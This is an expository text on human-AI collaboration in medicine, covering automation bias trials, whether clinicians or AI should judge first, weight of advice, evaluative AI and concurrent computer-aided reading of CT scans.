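Reviews of medical studies reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* pooled 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, more so for juniors than for seniors, but that a clinician and AI together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but described the evidence as highly uncertain.

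People sometimes improve on a model's proposals. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of managing stock: a person using a recommendation from a conventional formula, a language model using the same kind of recommendation, and a person given the language model's proposal. The third scored 0.534, about 10% above the better of the other two, which scored 0.484. The kind of task may have helped, because a person who thinks an order for 100 boxes is slightly too large can change it to 90, whereas someone reviewing a yes-or-no answer can only keep it or reverse it.

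It isn't enough for a person and an AI system together to outperform each of them working alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that a pair can pass this test by doing only slightly better than a person and a system that both perform poorly. The test also ignores the time and effort the improvement takes, and nobody can calculate the result until the true answers are known.

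Accuracy also counts every error equally. In the earlier emergency department example, the sepsis model classifies 880 of 1,000 patients correctly, missing 40 with sepsis and wrongly flagging 80 without it. Suppose a nurse reviewed every score, found 20 of the 40 missed patients and raised 40 more false alarms. The pair's accuracy would be 86%, lower than the model's 88% alone. Most hospitals would probably still accept two needless checks for each extra case of sepsis found.

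### Why a better system is harder to improve

For a yes-or-no judgement, three numbers determine how accurate the pair is. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *k* the chance that the operator keeps a right output, and *f* the chance that she corrects a wrong one. The system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the pair gets these right if she keeps the output. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the pair gets these right if she overrides it. So

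$$\text{joint accuracy} = a \cdot k + (1-a) \cdot f$$

Suppose the operator keeps 95% of right outputs and corrects 30% of wrong ones. If the system is 90% accurate, then in every 1,000 outputs she wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right ones and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones. Together they are right 88.5% of the time, 1.5 percentage points worse than the system alone. If the system is only 60% accurate, she wrongly overrides 30 of the 600 right outputs but corrects 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Together they are then right 69% of the time, 9 percentage points better than the system alone.

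The operator improves on the 60% system, but she might do better still without it. Suppose she is right 75% of the time unaided, whether or not the system would have been right. In the 600 cases where the system is right, its advice raises her right answers from 450 to 570. In the 400 where it is wrong, its advice lowers them from 300 to 120. She gains 120 right answers and loses 180, so she would do better without the system. With the 90% system, she does far better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone.

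The pair beats the system only when the operator corrects more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones:

$$(1-a) \cdot f > a \cdot (1-k)$$

As the system improves, the person reviewing its outputs has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. The table shows the share of wrong outputs she must correct to be as accurate as the system alone.

| System's accuracy | If she keeps 95% of right outputs | If she keeps 99% of right outputs |
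|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 97% | Impossible | 32% |

At 97% accuracy, the system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases. An operator who rejects one right output in twenty introduces about 48 new errors, so she would make the results worse even if she corrected all 30 of the system's. With very accurate systems, an operator therefore helps most by overriding rarely and only with good evidence. At 90% accuracy, raising the share of right outputs she keeps (*k*) by one percentage point improves the results nine times as much as raising the share of errors she fixes (*f*) by one point.

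The operator's two rates vary with the cases, with how the system presents its answer and with whether she judges the case before seeing that answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical studies, from which both rates can be calculated. In all seven, doctors gave their own diagnosis, then saw the system's, then made a final decision.

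| Task | Doctor alone | System alone | Pair | Right outputs kept (*k*) | Wrong outputs corrected (*f*) | *f* needed to match the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% | 39% |
| Ulcerative colitis videos | 83% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 63% | 41% |
| Colorectal lesion videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 15% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 39% | 42% |
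| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Gut bleeding videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 84% | 49% | 82% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% | 40% |

Every pair did better than the doctors alone, but only the top three also did better than the system alone. In those three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the system, which matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024. In the other four, the system was more accurate than the doctors, and adding the doctors made its results worse. The X-ray result needs caution because the study's description (7 orthopaedists and 12 images) implies 84 judgements, but the counts add up to 288. Five of the studies simulated the AI's output.

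Campagner and colleagues' counts from the four failures suggest that too much trust in the system was a smaller problem than too little, at least among doctors who had already committed to an answer. Doctors who began with the wrong answer rejected right advice 59% to 84% of the time, while those who began with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice only 9% to 15% of the time. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless see a "dominance trap" in these failures, in which a strong system erodes people's willingness to correct it.

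The colorectal study, which used a real AI tool, also shows why wrong outputs are hard to correct. Before seeing any advice, the endoscopists were right in 86% of the cases that the AI got right but only 52% of those it got wrong, so the AI's errors were largely on cases that people also found difficult. After they saw the wrong advice, their accuracy on those cases fell to 42%. Across 10,580 judgements, the advice added 654 right ones where the AI was right and removed 295 where it was wrong.

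### How well doctors catch wrong advice

Randomised trials can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly, because the experimenters decide which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary medical resources.

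Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning, and the group with errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with errors and 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

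These averages combine three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice, so they understate the harm from wrong advice. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they reached the right diagnosis on about 54% to 62% of the altered ones, depending on whether the calculation uses the adjusted difference. The formula still works for diagnoses with many possible answers if *f* counts only cases where the doctor reaches the right one. With *k* at 90.5% and *f* in that range, these doctors would improve a system that was right up to about 85% of the time and worsen a more accurate one.

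That is a rough estimate from a small trial. It includes doctors who never opened the recommendations, so those who read the wrong advice probably did worse than it suggests. The errors were planted, and a language model's natural errors might be easier or harder to spot. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

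A doctor who uses the same system every day might learn where it goes wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with doctors recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

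In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

The doctors' choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover because more of them got the drug, compared with 14 of the 30 others. A doctor could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients across the two groups. A sepsis alert could mislead staff in the same way. If they give prompt antibiotics to everyone the model flags and most of those patients do well, they may credit the alert even for patients who never had sepsis.

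The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups respectively, although the correct answer was 0. The average doctor left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that these patients recovered just as often without the drug. In practice, doctors would also have a patient's history and test results, which the experimenters deliberately left out.

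A more basic objection to blaming automation for such results is that wrong information may mislead people whatever its source. The first Qazi trial compared wrong advice with right advice, both from ChatGPT. No group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial can't show that doctors defer to a machine more than to other sources. Vinas and colleagues had no such group either. Their earlier experiments support the objection, because members of the public showed the same pattern with labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI.

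If an operator misses 40% of a system's wrong outputs, the reason doesn't change the pair's accuracy, but it does affect what a hospital should do. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them about machines should help. If any confident wrong suggestion misleads them, they may need a habit of checking suggestions against the patient's record, including those from senior colleagues.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested an on-screen warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. To produce each rating, the researchers averaged ratings from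 three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the gain. The traffic light reminded doctors to be careful, but it also gave them a second opinion from three other models. A fair comparison would include those models correcting the recommendation without a doctor.

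The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. If the whole gain came from those cases, it was about 15 points across them. With a system that is wrong one time in ten, the same improvement would add 1.5 points overall. Doctors would lose all of that if false red lights led them to reject 2% more of the right recommendations.

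## Turn-taking: whether the person or the system judges first

The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' second trial appeared on the screen together with the advice it rated. A hospital could instead hide the advice until the doctor has answered, then show it and let her revise her answer. That would change the order from AI-first to human-first, which Gomez and colleagues call AI-follow assistance.

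Suppose a triage nurse assesses everyone who arrives at an emergency department, and a model scores the same patients for sepsis. The model puts one man's risk at 70% because of his blood results. Judging alone, the nurse would put it at 30% because he is alert and chatting.

| Step | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model scores the man at 70%. It has his blood results but no information about how he looks. | The nurse examines the man, reads his results and records 30%. The screen hides the model's score. |
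| 2 | The nurse sees the 70%, then examines the man. | The nurse sees the 70% and learns that it is 40 points above her own estimate. |
| 3 | She records 60%. | She checks him again and records 40%. |
| Figures on file | 70%, 60% | 30%, 70%, 40% |

The nurse who sees the model's score first can use it to direct her examination, for instance by counting the man's breaths more carefully. But she doesn't find out that she would have disagreed with the model by 40 points. Anyone who reads the file later sees a gap of only 10 points and might conclude that the two judgements were similar.

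Having the person judge first only works for cases that someone would judge anyway. If an alert sends a nurse to the bedside, she knows the patient's score is high before she makes her own judgment. Most experiments on turn order therefore use tasks such as reading X-rays, where a person looks at every case.

### Anchoring and cognitive forcing

The main worry about AI-first is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first piece of information. The AI-first nurse starts from 70% and works down. Another person's judgment can also be an anchor. In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that they agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first.

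AI advice can also change what evidence a person collects, and being willing to disagree with the AI doesn't help someone who hasn't looked at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, they looked at the lesion less often and for less time, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

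Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain overreliance with a theory that divides thinking into fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Slow thinking takes effort, so people rarely examine each recommendation and instead rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs that doctors already use. Making the operator answer first should work the same way, because she has gathered her own evidence by the time she sees the advice and, if the AI disagrees, has a reason to ask why.

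But a person's own first answer can also become an anchor. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse their decisions and that reopening a finished judgement takes effort. This may explain why doctors who began with the wrong answer mostly rejected correct advice in four of the human-first studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

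Thinking harder also can't supply missing knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't think of it, however long the AI's answer is delayed. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

### Weight of advice

Researchers can measure how far advice moves a numerical judgement with the weight of advice:

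$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

The human-first nurse moved from 30% to 40% after seeing advice of 70%. She moved 10 points across a 40-point gap, so her weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway to it, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the initial judgement is close to the advice. If she had started at 68% and finished at 72%, her weight would be 2, although she barely changed her mind. If the initial judgement equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

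The formula needs an initial judgement, which only a human-first design records. The AI-first nurse's final answer was 60%. The advice had a weight of 0.75 if she would have said 30% without it, but only about 0.17 if she would have said 58%. Researchers who study AI-first work therefore have to compare groups of people who saw different advice or none. A weight measured in a human-first experiment may not apply to AI-first work, because committing to an answer before seeing advice may reduce the weight people give it.

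With yes-or-no answers, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average is the share of disagreements in which the operator switches. A high average is good only if the advice is usually better than the operator's first answer.

### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to show it.

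| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but participants in the forcing designs still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference. Only one of the three forcing designs had the person judge first, and most of the analysis pooled all three. Results did not differ significantly among the designs, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for any particular order.

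The benefit was larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, their score on the full task of picking the ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. The other participants' score rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

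Professionals doing their own job were less affected by the order. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven worked AI-first and eight worked human-first. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. The AI-first group identified 71% of the flagged findings, and the human-first group identified 65%.

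The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings just below and just above the 60% confidence threshold for flagging. The AI-first group identified 20% of the unflagged findings with an AI confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of the flagged findings between 60% and 65%. The human-first group identified 25% and 40%, respectively. A few points of confidence can hardly explain the AI-first group's jump of 28 percentage points, so the flag itself must have influenced them.

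The human-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of advice of about 0.05. In 47 of the revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged 11% of all findings, or about 1,160 across the eight radiologists, so these additions raised the share of flagged findings they identified from roughly 61% to 65%. If the AI-first group would also have identified 61% unaided, seeing the flags at the start raised their share by about 10 percentage points.

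None of this had much effect on accuracy, which was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group. The AI alone reached 94%. Radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step did not add time. When they disagreed with the AI, radiologists in the AI-first group more often said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is a useful safeguard.

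In an unplanned analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that anchoring was concentrated in findings not critical to the animal's health. AI-first radiologists identified 76% of flagged non-critical findings, against 65% for the human-first group. For critical findings, the shares were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when more was at stake.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect of wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

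| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last row comes from only five radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Seeing ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one probably also raised the radiologists' trust. The experiment shows that wrong advice can badly mislead radiologists. People often cite it to argue for human-first reading, but it had no human-first group, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would have resisted the wrong advice after writing down their own category.

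### Two trials from 2026

More recent trials have compared the two orders, and their results differ. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences.

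Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested an AI that became less accurate over time. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers made 90% of the AI's recommendations correct for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

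| | Everett and colleagues | Schlicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 physicians in training, 31 senior physicians | 18 final-year medical students, 19 physicians in training, 11 experienced physicians |
| AI-first / human-first | 27 / 43 | 24 / 24 |
| What they heard about the AI | Its output could contain errors or gaps | It was 96% accurate in validation |
| The AI alone | 87% | 90%, falling to 0% |
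| Final score, AI-first | 85% | 65% in the last ten recordings |
| Final score, human-first | 82% | 52% in the last ten recordings |

Both orders helped physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial. Physicians scored 75% without AI, and gained about 7 points when they judged first and about 10 points when the AI did. The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's own initial answers, so the 7-point gain compares the same people before and after, whereas the 10-point gain compares different people. The 3-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant.

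AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This was a secondary result, and the test treated every case as independent even though each physician completed several. After seeing the AI's analysis, human-first physicians improved on these decisions in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

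The two groups differed in more than the order, because the human-first physicians saw the AI's comparison of the two analyses immediately, while the AI-first physicians could choose whether to look at it.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers anchored the AI's. The human-first physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of human-first cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen the physician's answers, its list included all three only 3% of the time.

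A physician who sees her own three diagnoses in the AI's analysis may take this as confirmation, even though the AI has partly copied her. A simple solution is probably for the software to run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and only then give it the physician's answers to compare. Many predictive models score a case without such input, but their scores can still depend on staff judgment. For example, if a sepsis model uses whether a doctor ordered a particular blood test, its score partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

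Schlicker and colleagues expected the human-first group to cope better with the failing AI. The two groups performed about equally across the whole experiment, but the human-first group did worse in the last ten recordings. That group's accuracy before seeing the advice had not fallen significantly. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was always wrong, it contradicted every correct first answer. Any drop in accuracy between the first and final answers therefore came from participants abandoning correct answers.

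Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, three people in each group mentioned it. When the researchers asked specifically about changes in the system, 42% of the AI-first group and 33% of the human-first group did.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the system explains part of the pattern. Suppose that human-first costs *c* percentage points when the system is right, because people reject more good advice, and gains *g* points when it is wrong. Using the joint-accuracy formula from the previous section, human-first does better overall when the system's accuracy *a* is below a certain point:

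$$a < \frac{g}{g + c}$$

Buçinca and colleagues' figures imply that with forcing, people scored about 5 points lower on questions where the AI was right and 19 points higher where it was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is about 79% accurate. Their simulated AI was close to that, at 75%, which would explain why they found no overall difference. For the findings on which radiologists were most likely to agree, Fogliato and colleagues report that human-first scored 2 points lower than AI-first when the AI was right and 4 points higher when it was wrong. Those effects cancel out at 67% accuracy, although differences this small could be chance. AI-first came out slightly ahead both in their study, where the AI was 94% accurate, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI alone scored 87%.

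By this reasoning, having the person judge first should have helped most when Schlicker and colleagues' AI was wrong every time, but it didn't. The AI's perceived accuracy may have mattered more than its real accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that their errors are unrelated. With two possible answers, they disagree only when one of them is wrong. By her estimate, only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and only she is right in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. She should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, so switching to its answer is sensible whether she judged first or second.

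If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the same calculation gives 12% and 32%, and she should keep her own answer. Even if she is made to think first, she won't know that the 96% is out of date. Schlicker and colleagues gave everyone the same figure, so they couldn't test this explanation. A trial could test it by telling half the participants the 96% figure and giving the other half no figure.

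When the doctor judges first, a rise in disagreements with the AI can warn that it is malfunctioning. On the same assumptions, the doctor would disagree with a 90% accurate AI about 26% of the time, with a 60% accurate AI 44% of the time, and with one that is always wrong 80% of the time. Participants evidently found the change hard to notice while concentrating on successive recordings, but a computer could easily count the disagreements. A hospital that collected first answers, even for a sample of cases, could track the disagreement rate and investigate when it rose. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to spot a malfunction.

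A loss of confidence might explain why the human-first group did worse, rather than just no better. As the AI got worse, these physicians became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians began to doubt themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. In the last block, the AI contradicted human-first physicians every time they were right, whereas an AI-first physician who silently dismissed a recommendation had no recorded answer for it to contradict. This explanation fits the data, but Schlicker and colleagues describe it as tentative.

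Experience gives people some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of ratings calling the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues found the same trend, but the effect was large even among experts. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, experience made no difference, though only 11 participants were experienced physicians.

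The kind of task probably also matters. A physician writing a list of diagnoses can add one from the AI without giving up her own. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 14 physicians who answered before the AI did asked it nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed something in their answers. But a radiologist who has marked a finding as absent has to reverse her own judgment to accept the AI's flag, and Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists rarely did so. Having the person judge first therefore looks more promising for open-ended work, provided the AI hasn't seen the person's answer.

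People may also accept advice about what to do even when they resist it about what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors with misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Similarly, Everett and colleagues found that the order affected the final diagnosis and next steps but not the listing of evidence.

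Some of the disagreement may be noise. Everett and colleagues planned for 225 cases, enough to detect a 10-point difference. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,500. Their confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI.

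The last block of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment showed a gap of 12.5 points in favour of AI-first, but individual scores varied widely. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the gap from about 2 points in favour of human-first to 27 in favour of AI-first. Their statistically significant result was that the difference between the groups changed across the four blocks. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that human-first isn't a reliable defence against a failing system, but weak evidence that it does harm.

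A hospital with a system far more accurate than its staff has little reason to expect better decisions if staff judge first. It might still choose that order to record what staff can do unaided, or because, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, assessing cases independently may help doctors keep their skills.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller has proposed an approach he calls evaluative AI, which avoids having to choose whether the person or the system judges first. The person considers a possible answer, and the system shows the evidence for and against it without having to recommend one. In the earlier example, the nurse would ask about sepsis and see which of the man's results point towards it and which point away.

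Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called weight of evidence, which is unrelated to the weight of advice. For a possible answer *h* and a piece of information *x*, it is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60% of patients with sepsis breathe fast, compared with 20% of other patients. Fast breathing is three times as likely with sepsis, so its weight is log 3, or about +1.1. If 30% of patients with sepsis have a normal temperature, compared with 60% of others, a normal temperature has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. For a man with both signs, the total is about +0.4, which is mild evidence for sepsis. Adding the weights assumes that the two signs are independent among patients with sepsis and among those without it, which is rarely quite true.

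Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, without being told which price it supported. A third group, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the 12 questions.

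| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The evaluative group also scored best on a measure that rewards confidence when people are right and uncertainty when they are wrong, and took no longer than the others. People who saw unlabelled evidence often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge of houses.

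An AI that is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with a recommendation, evaluative AI reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. By the same calculation as before, the two balance when the AI is right about 76% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, and if people behaved in the same way, the two kinds of error together would affect about 27% of decisions with evaluative AI and 23% with a recommendation. (This treats both errors as equally bad. It also slightly flatters evaluative AI, because with three prices to choose from, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still pick another wrong one.)

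None of the participants in this experiment were professionals, and a doctor might want to see evidence for more than three possible diagnoses. The evidence also comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so it can contain the same mistakes. The correct price for one house was high, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. In a follow-up experiment in which people explained their reasoning, everyone using the evaluative system chose medium for that house.

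## Concurrent work: reading, steering and monitoring together

In concurrent work, unlike turn-taking, the result depends on what the person and the system each do from one second to the next. A radiologist may search a scan while the software's marks are on the screen. A driver and a computer may turn the same steering wheel, or the computer may drive while the person only watches.

### Reading a scan with the marks visible

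Radiologists take minutes to search a CT scan for lung nodules, small round spots that are occasionally early cancers, and they miss some. Software can mark likely nodules for them. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways of using these marks. When the software is a concurrent reader, the radiologist can see the marks while she interprets the images. When it is a second reader, she reads the whole scan before switching the marks on.

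In both arrangements the software has usually finished before the radiologist needs its marks, so they closely resemble AI-first and human-first work. But a search lasts longer than a single judgement, and the marks can steer her attention throughout. When the software is a second reader, she has to look at the scan again, but the marks can only add to her first findings as long as she keeps them. When it is a concurrent reader, she goes through the scan once, but she may search the unmarked areas less carefully because she expects the software to have covered them.

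*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of lung nodules published between 2010 and 2022, with 805 patients in total. One of them tested both arrangements.

| | Second reader | Concurrent reader |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting sensitivity | 5 | 3 |
| Sensitivity without software | 21% to 74% | 64% to 72% |
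| Sensitivity with software | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |
| Studies in the time estimate | 3 | 2 |
| Average change in reading time | 78 seconds longer | 11 seconds shorter |
| 95% confidence interval | 58 seconds shorter to 213 longer | 499 seconds shorter to 476 longer |

Three studies reported enough data to combine their detection results. With software, radiologists found about 14 more of every 100 nodules (95% confidence interval 11 to 18). This average mixes the two arrangements, so it can't show which one helps radiologists find more nodules. The ranges in the table can't show this either, because different radiologists read different scans, and some of the second-reader studies used much older software.

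Radiologists also raised between 0.05 and 1.86 more false alarms per scan in four of the five studies that counted them. Sensitivity rose by about 16 percentage points for the smallest nodules and 13.5 for medium-sized ones. Screening programmes don't routinely report nodules under 6 mm, so finding more of the smallest may not help patients.

Unaided readings took between 135 and 235 seconds in most of the studies, so another 78 seconds would lengthen them by a third to more than a half. A department that reads 100 scans a day would need over two more hours of a radiologist's time each day. Neither change in reading time was statistically significant. The concurrent estimate is almost useless because, with only two studies, the statistical method multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. Even the usual multiplier would give an interval from about 87 seconds shorter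 to 64 seconds longer. Singh and colleagues warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because they couldn't account for the same radiologists reading the same scans with and without software.

A better comparison has the same people use both arrangements on the same patients. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) analysed such data for CT colonography, in which radiologists search CT images of the bowel for polyps, growths that can become cancer. Sixteen experienced radiologists read 102 cases unaided, with concurrent marks and with second-reader marks, leaving at least a month between readings. Ten radiologists new to the technique read the same cases only unaided and with concurrent marks. Medicsight, which supplied the software, ran both trials.

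| Readers and arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, unaided | 57.5% | 91.0% | |
| Experienced, concurrent | 62.1% | 88.3% | 3.2 |
| Experienced, second reader | 64.4% | 89.0% | 6.0 |
| Inexperienced, unaided | 39.1% | 94.1% | |
| Inexperienced, concurrent | 53.2% | 88.0% | 11.2 |

The last column combines the changes in sensitivity and specificity:

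$$\text{net benefit} = \Delta\text{sensitivity} + \Delta\text{specificity} \times \frac{1}{W} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *p* is the share of screened people who have polyps, which Boone and colleagues set at 25%, and *W* is the number of false alarms people would accept to detect one more true case. *W* was 6 in an earlier survey of patients and health professionals. With these values, a lost point of specificity counts half as much as a gained point of sensitivity. For the second reader, the calculation is 6.9 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 5.9, which matches the published 6.0 apart from rounding.

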